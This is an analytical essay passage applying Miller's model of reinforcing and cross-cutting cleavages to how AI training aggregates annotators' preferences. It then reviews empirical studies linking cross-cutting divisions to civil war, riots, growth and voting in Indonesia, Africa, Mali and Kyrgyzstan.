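Miller's 1992 paper contains a simple model of who loses repeated majority votes. We can treat each prompt as an issue with two positions. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of people who hold the majority view on two issues, and let $r$ now stand for reinforcement instead of reward. Reinforcement is the amount by which the share of people on the winning side of both issues exceeds the share we would expect if people's positions on the two issues were independent.

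| | Majority view on issue 2 | Minority view on issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view on issue 1 | $p_1p_2 + r$ (win both) | $p_1(1-p_2) - r$ (win one) |
| Minority view on issue 1 | $(1-p_1)p_2 - r$ (win one) | $(1-p_1)(1-p_2) + r$ (lose both) |

No cell can fall below zero, so if both issues split 60 to 40, $r$ must lie between −0.16 and 0.24. In Miller's 1983 article, $r$ is 0.19 in the electorate with reinforcing cleavages and −0.01 in the one with cross-cutting cleavages.

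Miller defines a person's satisfaction as the share of issues on which they get their way, which here is 1, ½ or 0. The first vote satisfies a share $p_1$ of the population and the second a share $p_2$, so average satisfaction is $(p_1 + p_2)/2$. This average does not depend on $r$, because it is the same whether or not the two votes satisfy the same people.

It does make a difference to inequality, which Miller measures by how far people's satisfaction is from the average, ignoring sign:

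$$\text{inequality} = 2\,(p_1p_2 + r)\,(1 - \text{average satisfaction})$$

The formula holds because deviations above and below an average always balance, so their total is twice the part above. Since the average is at least one half, only people who win both votes are above it, and each exceeds it by 1 minus the average.

With two 60–40 issues and no reinforcement, 16 percent of people lose both and inequality is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.288. With full reinforcement ($r$ = 0.24), 40 percent lose both and inequality is 0.48. Average satisfaction is 0.6 in both cases.

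The gap widens as the number of issues grows. The table below applies Miller's model to two and ten issues that all split 60 to 40. In the middle row, half the population belongs to two fixed camps and the other half takes sides on each issue independently, which gives the midpoint between the extremes.

| | Lose both of 2 | Inequality, 2 issues | Lose all 10 | Inequality, 10 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
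| Fully reinforcing | 40% | 0.48 | 40% | 0.48 |
| Halfway | 28% | 0.38 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Independent | 16% | 0.29 | 0.01% | 0.12 |

If opinions are independent, adding issues brings everyone's share of wins closer to the average. With ten votes, about one person in six still loses more than half, but with a hundred votes, fewer than one in fifty do. An assistant that answers thousands of different prompts would treat people in such a population almost equally, even under plain majority rule.

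Fixed camps get no such benefit from more issues, and neither does the smaller camp in the halfway population, where a fifth of people lose every vote. Any two issues in that population have a cross-cuttingness index of 0.5, but the index doesn't determine how many people lose every vote. If people instead varied continuously in how often they agreed with the majority, the index could be the same with about 11 percent losing all ten votes. Finding persistent losers therefore requires counting each person's losses.

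### When the direction of the link matters

The electorate described earlier, in which nobody loses both votes despite an index of 0.33, has an $r$ of −0.16. If $r$ is 0.16 instead, the index is the same but 32 percent of people lose both. Inequality is then 0.416, whereas with the negative $r$ it is 0.16, which is lower than under independence. Majority rule is fairest when reinforcement is negative, meaning that losing one vote makes a person more likely to win the other.

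Miller argues that issues can't all be negatively linked, because if issue 2 is negatively linked to both issue 1 and issue 3, then issues 1 and 3 must be positively linked. This is true of strong links but not of weak ones. In the report's opening example, where ten people take turns losing, the average correlation between questions is −0.25. The average correlation among $k$ issues with the same split can't fall below $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.25 for five issues and about −0.01 for a hundred. Over many prompts, independence is therefore close to the best a developer can hope for.

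Even a well-mixed population can contain someone who always loses. Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman made a related point in reply to Miller, who seemed to assume in his 1983 article that a society without permanent winners would also have no permanent losers. Miller conceded that a society can have permanent losers without permanent winners, and gave an example with seven voters and three issues. Six of the voters hold the majority view on two issues and the minority view on the third, with a different pair dissenting on each issue. The seventh holds the minority view on all three. Every vote goes 4 to 3, so the seventh voter always loses, but nobody wins all three votes. The cross-cuttingness index for each pair of issues is 0.83.

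### Coalitions of minorities

Miller's 1983 article points out that the cross-cutting preferences that seem to help majority rule also threaten it, because people who each lose on some issue can join forces against the majority's whole programme. The economist Anthony Downs had called such an alliance a "coalition of minorities" in 1957.

A three-voter example from Miller's later paper fits two of the questions about an AI assistant. Ann, Ben and Chloe are deciding whether the assistant should swear when the user does and whether it should tell users bluntly when their novels are bad. Ann wants both. Ben likes bluntness but cares more about stopping swearing, while Chloe is happy with swearing but cares more about stopping bluntness.

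| | Ann | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Both | Bluntness only | Swearing only |
| Second | Swearing only | Neither | Neither |
| Third | Bluntness only | Both | Both |
| Last | Neither | Swearing only | Bluntness only |

If they vote on each question separately, both proposals pass by 2 to 1. Yet Ben and Chloe would both rather have neither proposal than both. Ann and Chloe prefer "swearing only" to "neither", and Ann and Ben prefer "both" to "swearing only". These majority preferences form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle, and every package loses to some other one.

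How often this happens depends on how strongly people feel. For two issues, a coalition of minorities succeeds if

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2) + r + F\,m > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $m$ is the share of people who win one vote and lose the other, and $F$ is the fraction of them who care more about the vote they lose. If two 60–40 issues are independent, $F$ has to exceed about 71 percent. If $r$ reaches 0.14, half the population wins both votes and no coalition can beat it. And if the people with mixed results care equally often about the issue they win and the one they lose, the coalition always fails, whatever the value of $r$.

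Tse-min Lin objected in 1991 that a coalition of minorities can become more likely when preferences cross-cut less, the reverse of what Miller had argued. Miller traced the disagreement to Lin's use of Rae and Taylor's measure of cross-cutting, which doesn't distinguish positive from negative reinforcement. Positive reinforcement makes the coalition harder to form, but negative reinforcement makes it slightly easier, since the required $F$ falls from 71 to 62.5 percent as $r$ falls from zero to −0.16. Lin found that the share of people who win both votes predicts such coalitions more reliably than cross-cutting does, and Miller's formulas support this.

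Miller concluded in 1983 that cycles can be good for democracy. Pluralists had already argued that people accept losing on one issue if they win on others. Miller added that when every programme can be beaten, today's losers can hope to win later on the same issue, which gives them a reason to keep following the rules.

Mackie argues that this can't work as a defence of majority rule. If cycles let any minority win, results are close to a random draw and may be far from what most people want, which would create more discontent than it relieved. If cycles are confined to moderate options near the centre, as Miller also suggested, hardly any minority goes from losing to winning. Mackie also cites surveys in which voters' preferences rarely form cycles at all. Early estimates that cycles were common assumed that every possible ranking is equally popular, which makes cycles most likely.

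Miller's own formula supports part of this criticism, since a coalition of minorities needs a lopsided distribution of intensity, at least when there are only two issues. Adding issues creates more combinations on which such a coalition might form, so Miller still expected cycles to become more likely.

For AI, the more serious problem is that outvoted annotators have little chance to form a new majority later. Parties that lose an election can look for new allies before the next one, so cycles may give them some comfort. Annotators don't get that comfort, because they usually don't know that they lost or who else did. If the developer collects new ratings from a similar population and refits the reward model, the same majorities win again.

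Some training methods do respond to cycles. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat, on average, in a majority vote. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. For Ann, Ben and Chloe, it would select "both", "swearing only" and "neither" a third of the time each. But if one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always selects it. Between two opposed camps of 60 and 40 percent, the larger camp's favourite is such an answer, so Nash learning gives the smaller camp nothing if there is no penalty for drifting from the original model.

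### Voting on principles or on a whole document

A developer who consults the public about an assistant's principles can ask people to vote on each principle or to choose between complete documents. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had people vote on each principle separately in their 2023 consultation. Voting on whole documents might seem better for minorities because it lets people trade what matters less to them for what matters more.

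Miller proves, however, that under majority rule the only document that could beat all others is the one that separate votes on each principle would produce. The proof assumes that each person's view of one principle doesn't depend on which others are adopted. If a document contains a minority position, a majority prefers the same document with that position replaced by the majority's, so the original can't be a stable winner. If the document produced by separate votes also loses to another, there is no stable winner.

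If there is no stable winner, whoever sets the order of voting has a great deal of power. Suppose Ann, Ben and Chloe compare two packages, then compare the winner with a third, and the winner of that with the fourth. If "both" faces "neither" first, followed by "bluntness only" and then "swearing only", the final winner is "swearing only". Other orders produce each of the other three packages, so a developer could get any of the four results without changing any votes. It could also influence the result by accident, if it compared drafts in the order its staff wrote them.

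Separate votes are also harder for an individual to manipulate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) models people's values as weighted sums of known features. Under this model, it proves that voting separately on each choice the AI system will face is strategyproof, meaning nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. The rule counts only which side a person takes, so they gain nothing by exaggerating how much they care.

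That protection has a drawback. Ben and Chloe each lose on the question they care about most, and separate votes don't let them show how much it matters to them. Strategyproofness applies only to individuals, so the two could still avoid these losses by trading votes, each agreeing to vote against both proposals, but annotators who never meet can't make that deal.

The assumption that views on different principles are independent may also fail. Someone might want the assistant to give an opinion on abortion only if it also has to explain the opposing view. If many people attach conditions like this, separate votes can produce a combination that few of them would have chosen, and Miller's proof no longer applies. Developers could combine such principles into a single vote.

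### How much average welfare RLHF loses

Counting wins and losses treats every disagreement as equally important. Economists often measure people's average benefit instead, which allows for some people caring more than others. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies this standard to training methods. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people could get as little as a third of the possible benefit.

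In the model, each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and a number $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If $\beta$ is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99.3 percent of the time. Someone who values the two answers almost equally chooses almost at random.

Some loss is unavoidable because choices show the strength of people's preferences only imperfectly. Suppose $\beta$ = 5 and about 2.5 percent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the rest. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, because the many people who lean slightly against the special answer offset the few who almost always choose it. The special answer still gives about 2.5 times as much utility on average as any other, but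 no method that uses only one comparison per person can identify it. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly $\beta/2$ from such data, and that Nash learning achieves this limit.

RLHF does worse. If the trained model can move any distance from the original model, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and at most on the order of $\beta^2$. If the trained model has to stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

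The exponential result comes from an example with three answers. With $\beta$ = 5, suppose 97 percent of people value answer $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0, while the other 3 percent value $b$ at 1 and the rest at 0. The original model almost never writes $c$, so training mostly has to choose between $a$, which is worth 0.19 on average, and $b$, which is worth 0.03. But nearly all the comparisons involve $c$. Against $c$, answer $b$ wins 3.6 percent of the time because its few supporters strongly prefer it, while $a$ wins only 3.2 percent. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$, and RLHF's error favours the minority, producing the answer that suits 3 percent of people and gives less than a sixth of the possible benefit. With $\beta$ = 10 and a much smaller minority, the loss can be about 500-fold.

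The example relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without one. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that Haghtalab also co-wrote, answers this for a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. If the two sets of answers have the same distribution, the distortion is proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If they differ, the distortion in a representative case grows with $\beta B$, where $B$ limits how far apart the two distributions are on a logarithmic scale. The paper concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

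The two papers are compatible, and together they give developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train. They are much less informative about who benefits. Suppose each person gets a utility of 1 when the assistant takes their side and 0 when it doesn't. In both populations of ten from the opening example, following the majority gives an average utility of 0.6, the highest possible. Majority voting therefore has a distortion of 1, a perfect score, both in the population where everyone loses twice and in the one where the same four people lose every time.

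The problem remains if some people care more than others. If the four care twice as much as the other six, their total stake is 8 against 6, so a method that maximises average utility chooses what the four want and the six lose every time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a way to measure a model's value to each person instead of its average value. They summarise everything a model does in a list of numbers, its impact $\psi$, which describes how far its choices promote each feature of an answer. If a person's weights on those features are $\theta$, the model's value to that person, compared with choosing answers at random, is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot \psi$. When two camps have opposite weights, $\theta$ and $-\theta$, any model that benefits the members of one camp harms each member of the other by the same amount. If 60% of people have weights $\theta$ and 40% have weights $-\theta$,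 the average is $0.2\,\theta$, which points in the same direction as the larger camp's weights. The model with the highest average welfare depends only on that direction, so averaging produces exactly the model the larger camp would have chosen.

If one camp cares only about swearing and the other only about how the assistant treats scripture, the same averaging can give each camp what it wants. The unequal results come from how preferences are arranged, and they can occur even when groups are the same size. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation with three groups of 20 simulated raters, in which a single reward model matched 56.2 percent of one group's choices and 40.3 percent of another's. This is weak evidence, since the model matched fewer than half of all choices.

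Wojtowicz and colleagues also study random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. It is strategyproof too, and they show that a single model can reproduce its expected effect on everyone. With two fixed camps of six and four, it would give the six their way 60 percent of the time and the four 40 percent, instead of 100 and 0 under majority rule. Average satisfaction would fall from 60 to 52 percent. If the ten people instead take turns losing under majority rule, each already gets their way 60 percent of the time, and random dictatorship would lower that to 52 percent for everyone without making the outcome fairer. A comparison of averages would show the same loss of eight percentage points in both populations.

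## Whether cross-cutting divisions keep societies stable

Following the majority gives the same average satisfaction whether the same four people always lose or everyone takes turns losing. A developer who wants to treat the two populations differently therefore needs a reason other than average welfare. Political scientists have long offered one, which is that societies are less stable when their divisions coincide than when they cross-cut. Until about 2010 they could hardly test this across many countries because they lacked international data on how divisions overlap. Tests since then suggest, more narrowly, that civil conflict is more likely where people's ethnic group predicts their income, religion or values. But this evidence comes from a small number of wars, and in Indonesian cities mixing was associated with more riots.

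### Why cross-cutting might help

The simplest mechanism is that cross-cutting divisions spread losses more widely. In Miller's cross-cutting electorate, 15 percent of people lose both votes instead of 35 percent, so fewer people have a reason to give up on voting altogether. Observing this directly would require records of who got their way on many separate policies, which cross-national studies of conflict don't have.

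Cross-cutting divisions also make bargains possible. Gordon and colleagues cite David Stasavage's account of Britain between 1688 and 1742, when landowners and financiers disagreed about taxes. Landowners were also divided over religious toleration, and those who favored it were closer to the financiers on that issue. The Whig coalition in parliament held together through compromises over religion, the succession to the throne and the land tax. The tax serviced the public debt, which let the government borrow cheaply and fight its wars.

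Such bargains can collapse when a different issue becomes important. In the 1830s, national politics in the United States was mainly about economic questions such as tariffs and a national bank, and the American Whig party had both pro-slavery and anti-slavery members. Southern Whigs joined Democrats in passing rules that stopped the House of Representatives from considering petitions against slavery. By 1854 slavery had replaced economics as the main division, the Whigs were collapsing, and the divisions no longer cross-cut. The Civil War began seven years later. The earlier calm was also exclusionary, since it depended partly on keeping abolition off the agenda and enslaved people could not vote.

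More cross-cutting can even leave the losing side worse off. In another of Gordon and colleagues' examples, factions A and B form a coalition and set policy halfway between them, about 2.9 units away from faction C. If C adopts A's position on one issue but becomes more extreme on the other, Rae and Taylor's measure of cross-cutting rises from 0 to one-third, yet C ends up about 3.5 units from the policy. This can happen because the measure reflects whether factions agree on an issue but not how far apart they are when they disagree.

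Gubler and Selway (2012) argue for a third mechanism in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*. They claim that cross-cutting divisions make it harder for a leader to organise a rebellion, because fewer potential fighters identify with a nationalist cause, the leader has less control over people who refuse to join, and communication within the group is worse. Horizontal inequality is inequality between ethnic groups rather than individuals. When a whole ethnic group is poor, its members can see evidence of their disadvantage every day, but a leader has more trouble convincing them that the group is disadvantaged if many of them are prosperous.

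The last mechanism is the sociological one, in which contact between groups creates sympathy. Artiles (2026) notes in *Ethnic diversity historical economic exchange and development* that recent research finds the benefits of ethnic diversity mainly at the local level, and that researchers have emphasised local interaction as the reason. National figures can't show whether people from different groups interact.

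All four mechanisms predict fewer civil wars where divisions cross-cut, so finding this correlation across countries would support the classical claim but not show which mechanism explains it.

### Civil wars

Selway looked for that correlation in *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010), using national opinion surveys to calculate how far ethnicity and religion cross-cut in each country. This index was a significant predictor of civil war in interaction with ethnic fractionalization, so the effect of one depends on the level of the other. That is plausible, because if 98 percent of a country belongs to one ethnic group, whether the other 2 percent share its religion probably makes little difference to the risk of war. Measures of a single division, such as ethnic fractionalization alone, weren't significant.

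The biggest weakness is that many of the countries that matter most have no surveys. In the dataset Selway published a year later, 61 countries had at least one civil or ethnic war between 1946 and 2008, but only 37 of them have data on cross-cutting. The missing countries could be more or less cross-cut than the others, so the results could be biased in either direction.

The surveys also date only from the 1980s onwards, while lists of civil wars go back to the 1940s. A war can drive a mixed population apart, so a survey taken afterwards could record reinforcing divisions that the war itself had produced. Selway found that scores changed little in most countries with more than one survey, which is somewhat reassuring, but a country that had a war in the 1960s has no earlier survey for comparison.

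Gubler and Selway studied over 100 countries, adding income and geography to the analysis, and also concluded that civil war is less likely where ethnicity cross-cuts other divisions. Their theory is about recruitment, but country-level data show only whether a war began, not whether would-be rebel leaders in cross-cutting societies tried to recruit people and failed.

Studies that count only ethnic wars could also make cross-cutting divisions look more peaceful than they are. Hechter and Siroky (2016), in *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, treat ethnicity and class as rival bases of solidarity. If one ethnic group is rich and another is poor, with little inequality inside either, they expect conflict along ethnic lines. If the groups have similar average incomes but each contains both rich and poor people, they expect conflict along class lines. Data from over 100 countries supported the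 theory. Mixing ethnicity with income may therefore replace ethnic conflict with class conflict, which a count of ethnic wars would miss. Such findings depend heavily on how researchers classify a rebellion by a poor ethnic minority, which could count as either kind.

Researchers don't fully agree on what counts as a civil war, either. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that lists of civil wars reflect different assumptions about who the parties are and when one war ends and another begins. Selway counted 99 civil or ethnic war onsets in 63 years, so reclassifying a few could change a result. Civil wars also break out in very different circumstances, as Moyer, Matthews and colleagues note in *Identifying Patterns in the Structural Drivers of Intrastate Conflict*, so an average effect may describe few individual wars well.

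### Riots in Indonesia

Comparing districts within one country avoids some of these problems, because every district has the same national government. Gubler, Selway and Varshney (2016) did this for Muslim-Christian riots in Indonesia in *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence*. They accept that cross-cutting divisions make civil war less likely, and they note that in India, strong demands for secession have come only from states such as Nagaland and Mizoram, where ethnicity, religion and region coincide. But they argue that the obstacles that frustrate a rebel leader matter less for riots, because joining a riot takes only a few hours, whereas rebels have to give up their normal lives.

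Gubler and colleagues calculated cross-cuttingness in 1997 for 246 regencies (districts) in 15 provinces and compared it with riots from 1997 to 2014. Where religion and income cross-cut more, riots were more likely and larger. They explain that when a minority does as well as a prosperous majority, the two groups compete for the same jobs, and members of the majority see the minority's success as a threat to their status.

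In rural areas, riots were less common where Muslims and Christians lived close together, but in urban areas they were more common. Gubler and colleagues argue that this is because villagers know their neighbours and depend on them, while people in cities can live side by side as strangers. This supports a limited form of the contact mechanism, in which people have to rely on each other and not just live nearby.

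The main weakness is that the researchers measured cross-cuttingness only once. During the 1980s and early 1990s, many Muslims and Christians had moved into new industries and places, so some districts that looked mixed in 1997 had become mixed only recently. Rapid change might have caused the riots, in which case a district that had been mixed for generations could be peaceful. Gubler and colleagues also expect different results where the majority is poor. And since all 246 districts share a national government, the design can't detect benefits from bargaining or changing coalitions at the national level.

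### Growth and public goods

Economic outcomes may be better evidence about bargaining, since politicians can fail to agree on schools and roads long before violence breaks out. Selway's 2011 article tests whether cross-cutting is associated with faster growth in income per person between 1972 and 2003. In the 96 countries with the necessary data, a score of 1 rather than 0 on the index for language and religion was associated with 2.88 percentage points more growth a year.

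Selway illustrates this with Myanmar, which scores 0.32. The estimate implies that with the average score of 0.76, Myanmar would have grown about 1.3 percentage points faster, a third more than its actual rate of 3.8 percent. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.39, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Myanmar's gain runs from less than 0.1 to about 2.5 points. The data include 1,781 yearly observations, but the index has only one value per country, so the comparison is really among 96 countries.

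The result also depends on which divisions the researcher picks. Selway tried four other cross-cuttingness indices. None was significant, and three had the opposite sign. If five unrelated indices had no effect, there would be about a 23 percent chance of at least one passing the usual significance test. With Rae and Taylor's measure, the pattern is reversed. The index for language and religion is negative and not significant, while the other four are positive and significant.

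Selway also finds that linguistic diversity seems to reduce growth less where religion cuts across language. The estimates imply that going from no linguistic diversity to complete diversity would lower annual growth by about 3.6 percentage points at a cross-cutting index of 0.5, and would have no effect at an index of 1. This matches the pattern for civil war, but the interaction between linguistic diversity and the index isn't statistically significant for growth.

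In *Economic versus Cultural Differences*, Baldwin and Huber (2010) compare how well several measures of ethnic difference predict the provision of public goods such as schools and clean water. Across 46 countries, they find that provision has a large negative relationship with between-group inequality, which is high when ethnicity and income reinforce each other. Ethnic fractionalization, cultural differences and overall inequality have no such relationship with provision. Bargaining could explain this, because a rich group that buys its own schooling and health care has little reason to pay taxes for a poorer group's. But the same correlation would appear if governments favoured their own ethnic group.

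A third factor could also explain Baldwin and Huber's result. Wimmer (2015) argues that ethnic diversity doesn't cause poor public services, and that both are legacies of states that were weak in the past. That argument is about diversity, not inequality between groups, but a similar one could apply here. A strong state might have built schools everywhere and narrowed the gap between groups at the same time.

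### How far values follow ethnic groups

Income, religion and region are only indirect evidence about people's values. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) measures values directly, using surveys from 76 countries. Its main source is the World Values Survey, which records people's norms, attitudes and preferences along with their ethnicity and language. The survey is the closest thing in political research to a set of annotators' judgements with demographic labels.

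Desmet and colleagues start with cultural fractionalization, the probability that two random people from a country give different answers to a random survey question. They then ask how much of this disagreement is between ethnic groups. Their measure of overlap, $F_{ST}$, comes from population genetics:

$$F_{ST} = 1 - \frac{\text{disagreement within ethnic groups}}{\text{disagreement in the whole population}}$$

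*Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), a summary for a wider audience, describes a hypothetical society of two ethnic groups, the Amhara and the Oromo, whose members are asked whether children should be obedient. If two-thirds of each group says yes, people disagree as much within the groups as in the whole society, and the overlap is 0. If all the Amhara say yes and all the Oromo say no, nobody disagrees within a group, and the overlap is 1.

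Across countries, the average overlap is about 0.012, which means that only 1.2 percent of the variation in people's answers is between ethnic groups and the rest is within them. If there are two equally large groups and the question has two possible answers, overlap is the square of Cramér's V, so we can convert it into Selway's index.

| Amhara who say yes | Oromo who say yes | Overlap | Selway's index |
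|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 0 | 1 |
| 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.012 | 0.89 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

An overlap of 0.012 therefore corresponds to a gap of 11 percentage points, which is larger than a reader might expect from "1.2 percent". A gap of that size could put majorities of the two groups on opposite sides, although nearly half of each group would disagree with its own majority. The figure is also an average over many questions, so it could be low even if ethnic groups sharply disagree on a few of them.

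Careless answers make the overlap look smaller than it is, but they can't explain a value as low as 0.012. If the Amhara and Oromo really disagreed completely and everyone gave the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, the overlap would fall from 1 to 0.36. It would fall to 0.012 only if people gave the wrong answer about 45 percent of the time, which is close to answering at random.

A country's ethnic diversity has essentially no correlation with its diversity of values. Pakistan, for example, is ethnically diverse but has fairly uniform values, while Germany is the other way round. The overlap between ethnicity and values is particularly low in Western Europe and Latin America and higher in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

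Desmet and colleagues used these differences between countries to test three explanations of civil conflict. People might be hostile to anyone with different values, to anyone from another ethnic group, or only to people from another ethnic group who also have different values. The data supported the third explanation. A one standard deviation increase in the overlap between ethnicity and values was associated with a 17 percent increase in the probability of civil conflict. Ethnic diversity by itself had no effect, and diversity of values seemed, if anything, to reduce conflict. Countries with more overlap also had worse public goods and were less developed.

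Desmet and colleagues call the effect on conflict large. If the 17 percent is a relative increase, it would raise a 10 percent risk to 11.7 percent, which is meaningful but not enough to predict which countries will have wars. Causation could also run the other way, because fighting between ethnic groups could push their values apart. The data can't show whether overlap leads to conflict because bargains fail or because leaders find it easier to recruit.

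Other researchers dispute the finding that ethnic diversity has no effect of its own. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, in *Ethnicity and Conflict* (2012), find that ethnic polarization and fractionalization are correlated with conflict. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers define the groups. In a study of language families, Desmet and colleagues found that divisions thousands of years old better predicted civil conflict, while finer distinctions between languages better predicted growth and public goods.

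The 98.8 percent figure agrees with Ali and colleagues' evidence that people within a demographic group often disagree about which AI answers are toxic. But comparing opinions with group labels can miss fixed camps that have the same ethnic mix. A developer can conclude that ethnic labels are a poor way to find people who keep losing, but such people may still exist.

### When power changes hands

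Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can rarely establish a cause. Guarnieri (2023), in *Cultural Distance and Ethnic Civil Conflict*, avoids much of this problem by comparing each ethnic group with itself at different times. The data cover 265 groups in 44 African countries from 1961 to 2017. Guarnieri measures each group's cultural distance from the government by how much its language differs from that of the ethnic group in power. When power passes to another ethnic group, some groups suddenly become more distant from the government, although their own culture hasn't changed.

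Conflict over government power became more common among the groups that had become more culturally distant, but not among those that had moved closer or whose distance hadn't changed. An increase of one standard deviation in distance raised conflict by 0.4 standard deviations. The groups had been following similar trends before the change of power. Guarnieri also compares groups in the same country in the same year, so a weak state or a national recession can't explain the difference. Exclusion from government itself makes groups more likely to rebel, but the effect of cultural distance remains after accounting for exclusion and income differences.

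The reaction came immediately after the change in leadership, when people still had the same neighbours and colleagues, so a loss of everyday contact is unlikely to explain it. The people making the decisions had changed, and the argument about who decides also applies to annotators who never meet.

Cultural distance made conflict over government power more likely but had no such effect on conflict over territory. Theories of conflict predict this difference, because groups that want different things are more likely to clash over a policy they all have to live with, while groups with similar tastes are more likely to compete for the same land. An AI assistant's default behaviour is closer to a shared policy than to land, because everyone who uses the default gets the same behaviour.

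The effect was smaller but still present where most spending goes on public goods that reach all groups equally. This suggests that people don't object to a distant government only because it spends public money on its own supporters. In the version published in 2025, Guarnieri concludes that groups disagree both about how the government distributes public goods and about which kinds it should provide. An AI developer could face the second kind of complaint even if its assistant worked equally well for everyone.

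This is stronger causal evidence than the country comparisons, but it addresses a slightly different question. Guarnieri measures how far a group is from whoever governs, not whether divisions in the population cross-cut. Language is an imperfect substitute for values, and the results may not apply outside Africa.

### Stability without acceptance

The classical writers mostly wanted to know whether democracies would compromise and survive. Civil war, growth and public goods are proxies for that. None of the cross-national studies described above measures whether elections stayed free or whether elected leaders weakened the courts and the press. Gubler and colleagues name four empirical tests of the original claim, two of which, by Ian Budge and Cornelius O'Leary, used surveys from Scotland and Northern Ireland in the early 1970s.

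The gap is wider for AI, since people who dislike how an assistant behaves complain, use it less or switch to another one rather than start an armed conflict. The closest evidence on this kind of discontent comes from a second part of Guarnieri's study, which uses surveys of more than 110,000 people in 28 African countries. Respondents were more likely to oppose a wide range of government policies if their ethnic group was culturally distant from the group in power. Most of these people were presumably not rebels, so a count of armed conflicts would not include their dissatisfaction.

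Gordon and colleagues point out that permanent losers may put up with their position if fighting it would do them more harm than good. A small, poor minority might lose every vote for decades without rebelling, and its country would look stable in the data. Annotators have even less opportunity to resist because they usually never learn that they were outvoted, so a developer would see equally little resistance whether different people lost each time or the same people always did.

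## How people act when their loyalties conflict, and how lines of division move

Experiments and surveys of individuals can test how a person with ties to both sides of a division treats the other side, which national figures on wars and public spending can't show. They suggest that a shared tie can make people trust a stranger more, though it doesn't reliably produce cooperation. Other research shows that divisions can move within a decade or two, so a developer's single measurement of them could go out of date.

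### Joking cousins in Mali

Mali has many ethnic groups but little ethnic voting. On an index used in *King Makers*, a study of ethnic politics in Africa, ethnicity predicts less than 20 percent of people's vote choice in Mali but over a third in Benin, Zambia and Kenya.

One proposed explanation is cousinage, or joking kinship. Families in the region historically formed alliances with families of other surnames, and people still invoke these ties. When someone called Keita meets a stranger called Coulibaly, the two may trade a standard set of jokes as if they were cousins. Keita is a Malinké name and Coulibaly a Bambara one, so this tie crosses an ethnic line. Other ties link surnames within one ethnic group.

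Dunning and Harrison (2010), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, tested whether these ties affect how people judge politicians. Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, set out the design and predictions before the main results were in. The researchers filmed actors giving a typical campaign speech, then showed it to people across the capital, Bamako, on a portable player with headphones. The speech was always the same, but the researchers varied the surname they gave for the politician. Because a Malian surname indicates both ethnicity and joking ties, they could vary the two separately. A participant called Keita, for example, might hear one of these names:

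| | Joking cousin | Not a joking cousin |
|---|---|---|
| Same ethnic group | Sissoko or Konaté | Diané |
| Different ethnic group | Coulibaly, Touré or three others | Diallo, Cissé or five others |

Some participants heard no surname, and others heard their own, which helped the researchers check whether people simply like a politician who shares their name. Participants then rated the speech and the candidate and said whether the speech made them want to vote for him.

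In a 2009 working-paper version, Dunning and Harrison report that shared ethnicity and joking ties both made the politician's promises more credible. Neither became the main basis for choosing a candidate, they argue, because the two cut across each other. Participants didn't know the politician and had no coalition to negotiate, so a cross-cutting tie can apparently affect people's judgement without contact or bargaining.

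The researchers assigned surnames at random, so differences in education or wealth are unlikely to explain the effect. But they recruited whoever was available in one city and reached too few women. Cousins were also hard to identify. In early trials, participants named the politician's ethnic group correctly 75 percent of the time from the surname alone, but they often mistook cousins for non-cousins and vice versa. The team therefore listed only widely recognised cousins, so the results may overstate the effect of less widely recognised ties.

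The experiment also can't establish why ethnicity matters less in Mali than in Kenya. Senegal and Botswana also have low scores on the same index. Senegal has joking kinship too, but Botswana is far from the part of West Africa where Dunning describes the custom, so something other than joking kinship must also be able to produce a low score. Mali is certainly unusual within Africa. *Co-Ethnics Co-Vote in Africa* (Mueller-Crepon and Bormann, 2026) pools surveys from 28 African countries and finds that shared ethnicity raises people's intention to vote alike by 17 percentage points, at least four times the effect of any other cleavage.

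Joking kinship has also failed to prevent conflict across the ethnic division that matters most in Malian politics. *What's to love about Mali* (Bridges from Bamako, 2013) points out that the Tuareg and the Songhay have come into conflict even though they are joking cousins. It reports that one Malian called this cousinage "non-binding".

### Ties that help one side more than the other

Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, surveyed 2,700 citizens of Kyrgyzstan in two rounds between September 2010 and January 2011, months after a major outbreak of ethnic violence. They combined survey questions with experiments to study how people respond when political leaders offer alliances along different lines of division. They argue that cross-cutting cleavages alone are not enough to produce cooperation, and that it also matters whether the ties are mutual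 and at what level the cleavages cross-cut.

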